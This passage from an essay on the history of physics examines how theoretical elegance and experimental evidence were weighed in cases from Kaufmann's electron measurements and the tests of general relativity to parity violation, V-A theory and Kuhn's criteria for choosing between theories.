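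By then he had several theories to choose between. Max Abraham, his former colleague at Göttingen, pictured the electron as a rigid sphere with charge on its surface, whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz pictured an electron that flattens in its direction of motion. He wanted moving matter to contract in this way because it would explain why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Einstein reached the same formula as Lorentz from his two principles, without any model of the electron, and it applied to every kind of body. If β is the speed divided by c, and m₀ is the mass at rest, the theories give these masses for an electron pushed sideways:

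**Lorentz and Einstein: m / m₀ = 1 / √(1 − β²)**

**Abraham: m / m₀ = [3 / (4β²)] × { [(1 + β²) / (2β)] × ln[(1 + β) / (1 − β)] − 1 }**

| Speed (fraction of c) | m / m₀, Abraham | m / m₀, Lorentz and Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| 0.75 | 1.37 | 1.51 |
| 0.90 | 1.82 | 2.29 |

The formulas differ by only 3 percent at half the speed of light, so Kaufmann needed very fast electrons. But the fastest electrons bend least, and their traces are the hardest to measure.

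Kaufmann analysed the 1906 data in three ways. He included a third model, by Alfred Bucherer, in which the electron flattens but keeps its volume. *Heuristics versus Norms* (Potters, 2019) reports that the Lorentz-Einstein formula came out worst of the three models in every analysis. Kaufmann concluded that the attempt to base physics on the principle of relativity had failed, and Lorentz was disheartened.

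Abraham's theory could also reasonably be called elegant. Some leading physicists hoped to reduce all of physics to electromagnetism, and his model of the electron fitted that programme. Lorentz's model did not, because it needed a non-electromagnetic force to stop the electron's own charge from blowing it apart.

### Einstein's reply and the later measurements

Einstein answered in a review article in 1907. He wrote that, given the difficulty of the experiment, one might be inclined to call the agreement with his theory satisfactory. But he admitted that the deviations were systematic and well outside Kaufmann's error limits, and that the theories of Abraham and Bucherer seemed to fit better. He thought only more varied data could show whether the fault lay in the experiment or in relativity. In a passage quoted in the Einstein Papers, he still assigned the rival theories a "rather small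 probability" because their assumptions about the moving electron had no support from theories that covered a wider range of phenomena.

This is an argument about prior odds, based on relativity's scope and its fit with the rest of physics. Einstein also doubted the experiment, which limited the Bayes factor. If one new experiment in five has a hidden fault, and such a fault would produce Kaufmann's result about as readily as Abraham's theory would, then the result is at least a fifth as probable under relativity as under Abraham's theory. The Bayes factor in Abraham's favour therefore cannot exceed 5, however small the stated errors, so someone who began at 20 to 1 for relativity should still have preferred it.

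Max Planck suspected a fault because, when he reanalysed the measurements, some of the points implied electrons travelling faster than light. He suggested that air left in the vessel had become ionised and disturbed the electric field. Wilhelm Röntgen reportedly also thought the observations too inaccurate to be decisive.

In 1908 Bucherer repeated the test with a different arrangement. He placed the radium at the centre of a circular apparatus with the electric and magnetic fields at right angles. He took one measurement from each plate and used it to calculate the electron's charge-to-mass ratio at rest. The correct theory should give the same ratio at every speed, and the Lorentz-Einstein formula gave the most consistent values. Bucherer, who gave up a theory of his own in accepting the result, told Einstein in a letter that the proof was irrefutable (Bucherer 1908). He said the result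 had astonished him because he had trusted Kaufmann's measurements when he began.

Bucherer's proof was weaker than he thought. Adolf Bestelmeyer objected that stray electrons might have shifted the curves, and asked for the exact dimensions of the apparatus. Bucherer replied that the curves were too sharp for that. Günther Neumann improved the apparatus and supported Bucherer in 1914, but he could use only 26 of his 55 plates. The curves blurred above 75 percent of the speed of light, where the formulas differ most. In 1938 C. T. Zahn and A. H. Spees showed that such an apparatus could produce a fairly sharp curve even when it was not working properly, so Bucherer's and Neumann's plates could not decide between the theories.

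Better evidence came from many more measurements, made on slower electrons. In 1916 Charles-Eugène Guye and Charles Lavanchy published results from more than 2,000 deflections, each measured in seconds, so the fields had no time to drift. The Einstein Papers date the first generally accepted data, which supported relativity, to about this time, almost a decade after Einstein's reply.

People often tell this story as a victory of elegance over data. The historian Michel Janssen, in a careful version of that view, suspects that physicists praised the experiments when the results suited them but accepted the formula mainly for theoretical reasons. Potters objects that experiments mattered too. On his account, Einstein and Planck treated relativity as a guide whose limits experiments could test, while Hermann Minkowski and Max von Laue treated it as a standard that every theory had to meet.

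The timing partly supports Janssen, because relativity had many supporters before the good data arrived. But "elegance" poorly describes what outweighed Kaufmann's result, since both sides could claim to have it. Einstein appealed to the breadth of the theory's support, Planck found signs of a fault in the experiment, and both asked for more measurements. Einstein was right to be cautious, but he did not override a sound measurement.

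### Three tests of general relativity

Einstein's general theory of relativity describes gravity as a curvature of space and time. While developing it, he used theoretical judgment to rule out some rival theories. *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments* (Hentschel 1992) quotes a 1913 letter in which he called Gustav Mie's theory of gravity fantastical and Gunnar Nordström's very reasonable. Nordström's theory predicted that gravity does not bend light, while Einstein's predicted that it does. Einstein wrote that theoretical arguments could not settle the question, which would have to be decided at the next solar eclipse.

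Before 1960, general relativity had three standard tests. It accounted for the advance of Mercury's perihelion without adjustable parameters, but Peebles considers this a dubious test because Einstein had been looking for that result. In 1907 Einstein wrote to a friend that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's motion. A theorist who keeps trying theories until one fits has in effect fitted the theory to the data, even if the final version has no adjustable parameters. This weakens the evidence only slightly, because very few theories as constrained as Einstein's would have given 43 arcseconds per century.

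The second test was the bending of starlight. General relativity predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. If light falls like matter but space is not curved, the bending is half that, 0.87 arcseconds, which astronomers called the Newtonian value. In May 1919 two British expeditions photographed stars around the eclipsed Sun and compared their positions with those in photographs taken at night. One party took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil. Arthur Eddington, who already believed the theory, took a third telescope to the island of Principe, where clouds hid most of the stars. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, directed the project.

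The smaller telescope at Sobral gave 1.98 ± 0.12 arcseconds, and the Principe telescope gave 1.61 ± 0.30. The other Sobral telescope, an astrograph, gave about 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, and the British astronomers discarded it as defective. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the discarded plates were as good as the others and that Eddington's bias had decided the outcome. Later writers turned their argument into a story of faked data.

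The accusation does not hold up well. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) points out that Dyson, who did not share Eddington's enthusiasm for the theory, made the decision after consulting Charles Davidson, who had operated the astrograph and judged it untrustworthy before anyone analysed the plates. The astrograph had lost focus during the eclipse, and its plates agreed with Newton only if its magnification had also changed substantially. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reanalysed all three sets of data in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) and concluded that the 1919 analysis was sound and that Earman and Glymour's contained an error.

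Eddington's own plates, from Principe, also contributed little. The published uncertainties are probable errors, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, the Principe result favours Einstein's value over the Newtonian one by a Bayes factor of only about 4, while the result from the smaller Sobral telescope favours it by about 100 million. The second figure can't be taken literally because it ignores the possibility of a hidden fault in the instrument, which was Dyson's main worry. He was fully satisfied only after astronomers got a similar result at an eclipse in 1922. Kennefick (2007) reasonably concludes in *Not Only Because of Theory* that the eclipse was not a very stringent test of relativity but gave good grounds for preferring Einstein's theory to Newton's.

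The third test was gravitational redshift, the stretching of light to longer wavelengths as it climbs away from a massive body. Astronomers state it as the speed that would produce the same shift by ordinary motion:

**v = GM / (Rc)**

where M and R are the mass and radius of the star. For the Sun this is only 0.64 km/s, and turbulent gas in the Sun's atmosphere produces shifts of similar size. By 1920 the solar measurements contradicted one another and on the whole counted against the theory. Eddington had told the mathematician Hermann Weyl in 1918 that they were "rather a severe blow", and hoped that Weyl's alternative theory might offer a way out. Some physicists looked for a way to keep general relativity without the redshift. Einstein refused, and Hentschel shows that he was prepared to abandon the theory completely if the evidence against it became irrefutable. In Hentschel's view,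 Einstein thought its assumptions depended on one another too closely for anyone to change just one.

Sirius B looked like a better place to measure the redshift. It is a white dwarf, a dead star with about the mass of the Sun in a body smaller than the Earth. In the 1920s Walter Adams and J. H. Moore measured its redshift with different telescopes, and both found about 21 km/s, close to the value Eddington had predicted. In 1932 Charles St. John listed both the predicted and measured values as 19 km/s.

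Both values were about a quarter of the correct one. Peebles (2016), in *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967*, explains that light from the much brighter Sirius A had contaminated the spectra, and that the astronomers had measured lines of metals that do not occur in white dwarfs. Using two telescopes did not prevent the error, because the same stray light could reach both. The prediction was wrong because the estimated radius of Sirius B was about four times too large.

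In 1971 Jesse Greenstein and colleagues used a radius for Sirius B of 0.0078 times the Sun's and a mass of 1.02 times the Sun's, which give a predicted redshift of 83 ± 3 km/s. They measured 89 ± 16 km/s. In *The gravitational redshift of Sirius B* (2018), Joyce, Barstow and colleagues obtained 80.65 ± 0.77 km/s with the Hubble Space Telescope, which agrees with the mass calculated from the star's orbit. Peebles supposes that astronomers accepted the earlier, wrong radius partly because the redshift calculated from it seemed to match the measurement, and he sees no dishonesty in their work.

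Even a correct measurement of Sirius B's redshift could not have distinguished Einstein's theory from Nordström's, which also predicted a redshift.

### Acceptance for elegance, and the tests that followed

Physicists nevertheless treated general relativity as established. By 1951, Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz's *The Classical Theory of Fields* presented it alongside electromagnetism, although electromagnetism had passed a great many tests and general relativity, by Peebles's count, about two and a half. Few people were trying to test it further. Of the 34 papers from a 1955 relativity conference in Bern, one dealt with the evidence for the general theory.

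Peebles calls the theory of that period a good example of a social construction, meaning that physicists accepted it for its elegance and on the authority of respected theorists. Its elegance lay in its simplicity. Einstein's equations are the simplest acceptable theory of their type for gravity that conserves energy and momentum locally, just as Maxwell's are the simplest acceptable theory of the corresponding type for electromagnetism that conserves electric charge.

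Peebles's description suits the choice between Einstein's theory and others like it better than the choice between Einstein and Newton, where Mercury's orbit and the eclipses gave real evidence. The difference became clear in 1961, when Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a version of a rival called scalar-tensor theory, in which an additional field sets the strength of gravity and lets it vary from place to place and over time. By the late 1960s Dicke expected light to bend by no more than about 0.93 times Einstein's value, or 1.63 arcseconds at the edge of the Sun. The eclipse measurements had typical errors of about 10 percent, so they could not separate the two theories, though elegance favoured Einstein's.

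Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, told a conference in 1957 that the three classical tests were "very flimsy evidence on which to hang a theory". His own reasons for wanting a different theory were also partly nonempirical. One was Mach's principle, the idea that a body's inertia depends on all the other matter in the universe. Another came from Dirac, who had noticed in 1937 that the electrical attraction between a proton and an electron is about 10⁴⁰ times their gravitational attraction, and that the age of the universe is also about 10⁴⁰ times a natural unit of atomic time. Dirac proposed that this is no coincidence, and that gravity weakens in proportion to 1/t, where t is the age of the universe.

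A measurement also supported Dicke's view. In 1967 he and Mark Goldenberg reported that the Sun is slightly flattened. If they were right, the Sun's shape caused part of Mercury's advance, and Einstein's prediction of 43 arcseconds was too large. In 1970 Dicke bet on the outcome with his Princeton colleague John Wheeler, who was confident in general relativity because of its elegant simplicity.

The tests went Wheeler's way, mainly because of new technology:

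- In 1960 Robert Pound and Glen Rebka detected the redshift of gamma rays over a height of 23 metres in a tower at Harvard. The predicted change is about 2.5 parts in 10¹⁵, and they confirmed it to about 10 percent. Pound and Joseph Snider reached 1 percent in 1964.
- James Brault, a student at Princeton, chose a line in the Sun's spectrum that turbulence hardly affects. In 1962 he found a redshift 1.05 ± 0.05 times the predicted one.
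- Irwin Shapiro's group bounced radar off Mercury and Venus and in 1968 reported that pulses passing near the Sun return late, as general relativity predicts. Radio signals to and from the Cassini spacecraft later confirmed this effect of the Sun to a few parts in 100,000.
- Two stars in a binary system discovered in 1974 are losing energy at the rate expected if they emit gravitational waves. In 2016 the LIGO collaboration reported detecting such waves directly.

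The Cassini result all but rules out the 7 percent difference that Dicke expected, and tracking of the Moon has put tight limits on any weakening of gravity. Peebles calls the outcome a striking success for nonempirical assessment. He is right, but Wheeler and Dicke both had nonempirical reasons for their choices, and physicists needed measurements to learn whose reasons were better.

### Dirac's advice and Einstein's last project

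In a 1963 essay for *Scientific American*, Dirac wrote that it is "more important to have beauty in one's equations than to have them ...". His example was Erwin Schrödinger, who first found an equation for the electron that obeyed special relativity. It gave the wrong details for the light emitted by hydrogen, so he put it aside and later published a less accurate equation that ignored relativity. Dirac explained that the first equation left out the electron's spin, and he thought Schrödinger should have trusted it and published it. He argued that a theorist with sound insight should not be too discouraged by a disagreement with experiment, because it may come from some minor feature that later work will clear up.

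This is partly a point about auxiliary assumptions, and it is sensible advice about which theories to pursue. Schrödinger's first equation was worth publishing, and physicists still use it for particles without spin. But it would have been a mistake to believe that it described the electron, because its disagreement with the measured hydrogen spectrum was real. Dirac himself found the equation that accounts for the electron's spin in 1928.

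Dirac's advice also gives no way to tell a minor discrepancy from a fatal one. It would have helped Einstein in 1906, when Kaufmann's data went against his theory, but Abraham could have used it to defend his rigid-electron theory when later data favoured relativity. Dirac's condition that the theorist must have sound insight does not help much, since people usually find out only afterwards who had it.

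From the 1920s until his death in 1955, Einstein looked for a unified field theory, a single set of equations for gravity and electromagnetism that would also explain why matter comes in particles. In a lecture at Oxford in 1933, he said that experience justified the belief that nature realises the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas. He still held that only experience could show whether a mathematical construction was useful in physics, but he now expected to find the ideas in mathematics.

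Einstein tried adding a fifth dimension and enlarging the geometry of general relativity in several ways. One of these, which he called distant parallelism, made front-page news in 1929. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli predicted that Einstein would abandon it within a year. Einstein took slightly longer, and wrote to Pauli in 1932 to concede the point. None of the theories produced a successful new prediction.

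When Einstein later tried to unify gravity with electromagnetism, he had no less mathematical taste or skill than in 1915, but he had much less evidence to guide him. He had started general relativity from the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, which experiments had confirmed very precisely. He had also known that any new theory must reproduce Newton's successes and might explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. He had no comparable fact connecting gravity with electromagnetism, and simplicity alone left him with too many candidate theories. He also paid little attention to the forces that experimenters were finding inside the atomic nucleus. In the 1960s, physicists unified electromagnetism with one of these, the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay.

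## Mirror symmetry and the weak force, 1928 to 1958

The weak force surprised physicists well before they unified it with electromagnetism. In January 1957, experiments showed that it distinguishes left from right, which most physicists had thought impossible. Later that year, theorists proposed a law for the force that contradicted four experiments, all of which turned out to be wrong.

### Why physicists trusted mirror symmetry

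Mirror symmetry, or *parity* symmetry, is the principle that the mirror image of any physical process is also possible under the same laws. Yang (1957), in *The law of parity conservation and other symmetry laws of physics*, imagines a man with his heart on the right and every molecule in his body reversed. If he ate mirror-image food, he should function as well as anyone else. Real people have their hearts on the left, but physicists attributed this to accidents in the history of life, not to the laws of physics.

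In quantum mechanics, each state of a system has a number, also called its parity. The parity is +1 if the state's mathematical description stays the same when all positions are reversed through a point, and −1 if the description changes sign. If the forces are mirror symmetric, the total parity cannot change, and physicists say that parity is conserved. Otto Laporte found the first sign of this in 1924, when he sorted the energy levels of iron atoms into two groups. An atom that emits a single photon always moves from one group to the other. In 1927 Eugene Wigner proved that Laporte's rule follows from the mirror symmetry of the electromagnetic forces in the atom.

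Physicists then applied the rule to nuclei, radioactive decay and each new particle. It was extremely useful, and Yang says they took its success as support for the symmetry itself. The rule was also attractive. Franklin (2005), in *The Violation of Parity Conservation*, quotes a textbook question about why left-handed and right-handed systems should differ at all, and says the principle quickly became "a sacred cow". According to *Mirror particles and mirror matter*, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought the weak force had to respect the symmetry because space itself does.

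This trust had already led physicists to reject a good idea. In 1929 Hermann Weyl proposed an equation for a massless spinning particle that comes in only one handedness. Pauli dismissed it in 1933 as inapplicable to physical reality, because it changes when left and right are interchanged. Hadjiivanov (2018), in *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A*, describes how theorists revived Weyl's equation in 1957 to describe the neutrino, a very light neutral particle that Pauli had proposed in 1930.

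### The theta-tau puzzle

Doubts began with two particles, called theta and tau, that physicists had discovered in cosmic rays. The puzzle arose in four steps:

1. A theta decays into two pions, which are lighter particles, and a tau decays into three.
2. A pion has parity −1, and the parity of a group of particles is the product of their parities. Two pions therefore have parity (−1)² = +1 and three have (−1)³ = −1, unless their relative motion changes the total.
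3. Richard Dalitz and E. Fabri showed in 1953 how the pions' directions and momenta would reveal the effect of their motion. By spring 1956 the measurements indicated that the theta and the tau have different parities. If decays conserve parity, they must be different particles.
4. But their masses agreed to within a fraction of a percent, and their lifetimes to within about 20 percent. Physicists had no reason to expect this of two different particles.

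The American Physical Society's history article *October 1956* lists several attempts at an explanation. Some proposed that the tau was slightly heavier than the theta, or that it had a high spin. Tsung-Dao Lee of Columbia University and Chen Ning Yang of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton suggested another symmetry, under which such particles come in pairs of opposite parity. None of these ideas worked. At a conference in Rochester in April 1956, Richard Feynman asked on behalf of his roommate, the experimenter Martin Block, whether the theta and the tau might be one particle whose decays do not conserve parity. Yang replied that he and Lee had looked into this without reaching a conclusion.

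### An untested assumption

Over the following weeks Lee and Yang reviewed the existing evidence for parity conservation. They found strong evidence for it in electromagnetism and the strong force, which holds nuclei together, but none in the weak force. In *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions* (1956), they called parity conservation in weak interactions "only an extrapolated hypothesis". Even the most accurate tests of the other forces were not precise enough to detect the tiny side effects that a violation in the weak force would cause.

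This was surprising because physicists had studied one weak process, beta decay, for decades. In beta decay a nucleus emits an electron and a neutrino. Lee and Yang wrote the interaction as a sum of ordinary terms, with strengths C, and terms that break mirror symmetry, with strengths C′. They found that the usual measurements, such as the electrons' energies and the angles between particles, depend only on sums of the form

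**|C|² + |C′|²**

The same total can come entirely from C or equally from C and C′. The old experimental results were therefore equally probable whether the weak force broke mirror symmetry or respected it. Their Bayes factor was 1, so repeating the experiments would not have helped decide between the two possibilities.

A real test needs a quantity that reverses in a mirror. Imagine a nucleus spinning about a vertical axis and emitting electrons upwards. In an upright mirror the spin reverses but the electrons still go up. If nuclei emit more electrons along the direction of their spin than against it, or the reverse, then the process differs from its mirror image. Lee and Yang proposed lining up the spins of many nuclei and counting the electrons at different angles θ from the spin. The number in a given direction would be proportional to

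**1 + α cos θ**

where α depends on the product of C and C′. Mirror symmetry requires α to be exactly zero.

Lee and Yang wrote that the theta-tau puzzle might suggest that parity conservation fails, but that too little was known about the particles to take the argument seriously. Yang later said that the idea had not appealed to them, and that frustration with the other explanations had driven them to it.

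Most other physicists expected the tests to confirm the symmetry. Feynman bet the experimenter Norman Ramsey 50 dollars to 1 that parity would hold, although he had raised the question himself. These odds imply about a 2 percent chance that parity fails, and Franklin reports that Ramsey recalled Feynman privately thinking the odds were much longer. Felix Bloch offered to bet his hat. Pauli wrote to a colleague that he did "not believe that the Lord is a weak left-hander" and would bet a very large sum on a symmetric result. He sent the letter from Zurich on 17 January 1957, two days after the experimenters had announced the opposite result in New York.

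### Cobalt and muons

Chien-Shiung Wu, a leading expert on beta decay at Columbia, began preparing the test before Lee and Yang submitted their paper, and gave up a long-planned trip to Europe and the Far East to do it. Wu (2008) explains in *The Discovery of the Parity Violation in Weak Interactions* that the experiment seemed worthwhile whatever the result, because even a symmetric result would set a limit on any violation. In June 1956 she telephoned Ernest Ambler at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington, whose laboratory could reach the necessary temperatures.

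In an ordinary piece of radioactive cobalt-60, the nuclei spin in all directions, so any preferred direction of emission averages out. To line them up, the team used a magnetic crystal with a layer of cobalt-60 about 0.05 mm thick on its surface. They magnetised the crystal while liquid helium carried away the heat, then removed the magnetic field, which cooled the crystal to about 0.01 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, a weak field can align the outer electrons of the cobalt atoms, and the much stronger magnetic fields of these electrons align the nuclei.

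A single fixed counter recorded the electrons that left along the axis. The team pointed the spins first towards the counter and then away from it, and compared the counts. Aligned nuclei emit more gamma rays in some directions than in others, so the team used other counters to measure the gamma rays and check how well the alignment had worked.

At first the surface layer warmed up and lost its alignment within seconds. Wu and two helpers spent three weeks growing large crystals to build a cold housing around it. The first housing collapsed because the glue failed in the cold, so they tied the next one together with nylon thread. In mid-December they saw a clear effect, which faded along with the unevenness in the gamma rays as the crystal warmed.

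The asymmetry was about 25 percent. For every three electrons that came out along the spin, about five came out against it. The underlying effect was larger, because only part of the sample was aligned and because the asymmetry also depends on the electrons' speed v:

**W(θ) = 1 + A × P × (v/c) × cos θ**

W is the relative number of electrons at angle θ, P is the degree of alignment (about 0.65), and v/c is about 0.6. Electrons bouncing off the crystal had diluted the effect, so Wu applied a correction factor of 3/2. This gives A = −0.25 × 1.5 / (0.65 × 0.6), or about −0.96. Since A cannot be lower than −1, the violation was about as large as possible.

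Wu held back the announcement to rule out other causes. The crystal's own magnetism might have steered the electrons, for example, so the team planned a control with a radioactive substance whose nuclei would not align. But according to Shi (2025), in *Scientific Spirit of Chien-Shiung Wu*, Lee mentioned the large effect at a department lunch on Friday 4 January 1957. Leon Lederman was there, and that evening he, Richard Garwin and Marcel Weinrich began another of the tests that Lee and Yang had proposed.

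Lederman's group used muons, heavier relatives of the electron that appear when pions decay. If this decay breaks mirror symmetry, the muons emerge with their spins lined up along their path, so no refrigerator is needed to align them. The group stopped the muons and used a magnetic field to turn their spins. As the spins turned, the number of electrons reaching the counter rose and fell. Under mirror symmetry, it would have stayed constant. The experiment took four days and used equipment that included a coffee can and Scotch tape. Lederman telephoned Lee at six in the morning on 8 January to say that parity was dead, and Wu's group finished its checks the next night. Jerome Friedman and Valentine Telegdi in Chicago, who had been studying the same decay since the summer, found the asymmetry by a different method.

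Friedman and Telegdi's result, at 4 sigma, was statistically the weakest of the three. Lee and Yang had not predicted the size of the effect, so an Occam factor reduces the maximum Bayes factor of about 3,000. The result would still have overcome Feynman's odds of 50 to 1 unless the Occam factor was below 1/60. Together, the three results left no reasonable doubt.

Opinion changed within days. On 19 January 1957 Pauli was still asking how certain the news was. Two days later he received the three papers, and he was soon asking why the strong force, unlike the weak force, is mirror-symmetric. Feynman paid Ramsey for the bet he had lost, and Lee and Yang received the Nobel Prize before the end of the year. By contrast, Peter Crüger was still rejecting Kepler's ellipse 15 years after its publication. Physicists gave up parity conservation faster because mirror symmetry predicted exactly zero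 asymmetry, the measured asymmetries were large, and two different decays showed them, so defenders had few auxiliary assumptions left to blame.

Physicists still preferred symmetry. Several, including Landau, now suggested that a mirror-image process is always possible if particles are also swapped for antiparticles. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and their colleagues found that some rare decays break this symmetry too.

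### The electrons of 1928

Lee and Yang had missed some earlier evidence. In 1928 Richard Cox, Charles McIlwraith and Bernard Kurrelmeyer, at New York University, bounced electrons from radium off two gold targets in turn, each time at a right angle. They hoped to show that electron waves can be polarized like light. They counted more electrons when the second bounce went to one side than to the other, though not in every run.

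Physicists can now explain this. Electrons from beta decay mostly have spins pointing opposite to their motion, which itself violates mirror symmetry. The first bounce changes their direction of motion much more than their spin, so they reach the second target with their spins pointing sideways. Electrons with sideways spins scatter unequally to left and right.

Cox's student Carl Chase continued the work. He found nothing at first, then discovered that his Geiger counters responded differently to fast and slow electrons. In 1930, with a different detector, he saw a difference between left and right in almost every reading. Cox's group had noted that their two arrangements differed in the same way as right-handed and left-handed axes. But nobody connected the results with parity, which Wigner had introduced into quantum mechanics only in 1927. Kurrelmeyer later said that the group's understanding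 of it had been almost nil.

Lee Grodzins pointed out the connection in 1959, and Franklin later worked out why physicists had overlooked it. The usual explanation is that others repeated the experiment with electrons from a hot wire, which do not show the effect, and lost interest when it disappeared. Franklin thinks this is only part of the answer. In 1929 Nevill Mott had used Dirac's theory of the electron to predict a different asymmetry in double scattering, between forward and backward, and for years experimenters looked for that one instead. Most failed to find it, but physicists kept Dirac's theory. They were proved right in the early 1940s, when a group that included Cox and Chase showed that the usual arrangement of the targets hid Mott's asymmetry. By then even Cox and Chase had forgotten their earlier result.

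The difficulty with the claim that Cox and Chase saw parity violation first is that they reported the excess on the wrong side. Grodzins suspected that someone had mislabelled the angles when writing up the experiment. Franklin agrees, because the effect depended on the electrons' speed as modern theory predicts, and because the experimenters changed their equipment too often for a lasting bias to be likely. Cox was undecided for years before he accepted this explanation. It is probably right, but the result is weaker evidence because its sign had to be corrected afterwards.

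Even if the result had had the right sign, physicists could have learned little from it in 1930, because nobody had yet proposed a rival hypothesis that made a difference between left and right probable. Astronomers had been in a similar position with Mercury's orbit before 1915, but they at least knew which theory the anomaly cast doubt on.

### V-A and the four experiments against it

The discovery that the weak force violates mirror symmetry left physicists without an agreed law for it. Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory treats beta decay as an event at a single point, where a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and a neutrino. Relativity allows five simple mathematical forms for such an event, called scalar (S), vector (V), tensor (T), axial vector (A) and pseudoscalar (P). They predict different spins and directions for the emitted particles, so physicists can distinguish them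 by experiment.

By the early 1950s experimenters had ruled out most combinations for beta decay, and a 1953 review settled on S, T and P, which was partly a mistake. The case for P came from Albert Petschek and Robert Marshak's analysis of one radioactive element, and it failed when someone measured the spin of the nucleus. The case for T then rested mainly on Brice Rustad and Stanley Ruby's experiment with helium-6, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Articulation of Theory* recounts.

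Theorists also hoped that one law would cover every weak process, since all of them have about the same strength. In April 1957 this looked impossible, because beta decay seemed to need S and T while muon decay seemed to need V and A.

Marshak and his student George Sudarshan, at the University of Rochester, concluded that the law was universal after all and that some of the experiments were wrong. They presented their theory in September 1957. Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann, at Caltech, reached the same law by a different route and published first, in January 1958. The law is called V-A ("V minus A") because it combines the vector and axial vector forms in equal strength with opposite signs. The weak force acts only on left-handed particles and right-handed antiparticles. A fast particle is left-handed if its spin points against its direction of motion. A mirror turns left-handed particles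 into right-handed ones, which the force does not act on, so the violation of parity is as large as possible.

In *Origin of the Universal V-A theory*, Sudarshan and Marshak (1994) list the four experiments that contradicted their theory. The table compares the original results with the later ones. The helium-6 figures are values of a in 1 + a(v/c) cos θ, where θ is the angle between the electron and the neutrino. A positive value means the two particles tend to leave in the same direction.

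| Experiment | Original result | V-A prediction | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between electron and neutrino from helium-6 | +0.33 ± 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.39 ± 0.02 |
| Handedness of positrons from muon decay | Left-handed | Right-handed | Right-handed |
| Pions decaying to an electron, per 10,000 decaying to a muon | None found | About 1.3 | 0.93 ± 0.37 |
| Uneven emission of electrons from aligned neutrons | Too large for V-A | Small | 0.15 ± 0.08 |

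The helium-6 result was the most serious. It agreed with the tensor form and was 8 sigma from the V-A prediction. Taken literally, it favoured T over A by a Bayes factor of roughly 10¹⁵. But to work out the angle, Rustad and Ruby had to know where each atom decayed, and they assumed the helium stayed within a small chamber. In 1958 Wu and Arthur Schwarzschild calculated the gas flow, built a model of the system and found that about 12 percent of the helium was outside the chamber. A new experiment that avoided the problem gave −0.39, which is almost 3 sigma from the V-A value but 36 sigma from the tensor value.

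New measurements also overturned the other three results. The measured neutron asymmetry had already fallen to an acceptable value by January 1958, and another group had found the positrons to be right-handed. Later that year experimenters detected the missing pion decays. These decays are rare because a pion has no spin, so the electron and its antineutrino must have the same handedness. The antineutrino is right-handed, so the electron must be too, and the weak force almost never produces so light a particle with that handedness.

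V-A also passed a new test in December 1957, when Maurice Goldhaber, Grodzins and Andrew Sunyar reported an experiment on europium-152 which showed that neutrinos are left-handed.

### What each side had to go on

The physicist Sheldon Glashow, quoted in *The Legacy of George Sudarshan* (2019), called Sudarshan and Marshak's request that all four experiments be redone "theoretical physics at its zenith". If the experiments had held up, the request would probably now be an example of theorists refusing to accept data. The useful comparison is therefore between what the defenders of parity knew in 1956 and what the proponents of V-A knew in 1957.

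Sudarshan and Marshak, like the physicists who had assumed mirror symmetry, relied on an attractive symmetry. They derived V-A from a principle called chirality invariance, which treats the left-handed and right-handed parts of each particle separately, and they described it as elegant. But they also had evidence about the weak force itself, whereas mirror symmetry's excellent record came only from other forces.

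The experiments on beta decay also contradicted one another. Sudarshan and Marshak had narrowed the choice to either V with A or S with T, since other mixtures failed to fit the data or gave neutrinos different handedness in different decays. A measurement on argon-35 favoured V and one on helium-6 favoured T. Neither pair included both, so at least one measurement had to be wrong. Muon decay then favoured V with A, provided that a single law covered both muon and beta decay. This gave physicists a reason, independent of the theory's elegance, to doubt the helium result.

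Proposing V-A was still risky. Even if possible hidden faults limit each contrary result to a factor of 5, as in the example of Kaufmann's electrons, four independent results can count against a theory by a factor of up to 625. Gell-Mann himself, in a 1957 review with Arthur Rosenfeld, called V-A the "last stand" of the universal law and the helium result a very serious objection. Sudarshan and Marshak openly accepted the risk, writing that if any of the four results stood, they would have to give up the universal law or one of two assumptions about neutrinos and related particles.

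Before the cobalt-60 experiment, a careful physicist could have known that confidence in parity was too high, as Lee and Yang showed by reviewing the literature. In 1957, the same physicist could have seen that the evidence against V-A was weaker than its error bars suggested, because it conflicted with other measurements and nobody had yet confirmed it independently. Independent confirmation matters because separate experiments are unlikely to share a hidden fault. Both were good reasons to do more experiments, but nobody could have known beforehand that parity would fail or that V-A would succeed.

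Certainty would have been a poor guide to whether a theory was correct. Feynman had bet 50 to 1 that parity was conserved, and lost. Within a year he was convinced, correctly this time, of the V-A theory, which he remembered as "sparkling" and "shining brightly" in his mind.

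## How scientists weigh one virtue against another, 1962 to 2025

In 1957, the physicists who backed V-A weighed the unity of a single law against its disagreement with four experiments. They were right, but they had no rule for deciding how much disagreement to accept for the sake of unity. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, argued that no rule could settle such questions for every reasonable scientist.

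### Kuhn's five criteria

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described most research as work within a *paradigm*, the theory, methods and model solutions that a field takes for granted. Occasionally a field replaces its paradigm, as astronomers did when they gave up Ptolemy's system. Kuhn held that arguments over such a change are circular, because each side relies on the standards of its own paradigm. He recognised "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". The chemist Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory of burning. Kuhn thought him unreasonable to resist for so long, but denied that his resistance ever became unscientific.

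Critics said that Kuhn had turned the choice between theories into "mob psychology". He replied in a 1973 lecture, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, which lists five features of a good theory:

- **Accuracy:** its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- **Consistency:** it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories about related matters.
- **Scope:** it explains much more than the facts it was designed for.
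- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it reveals new phenomena, or new connections between known ones.

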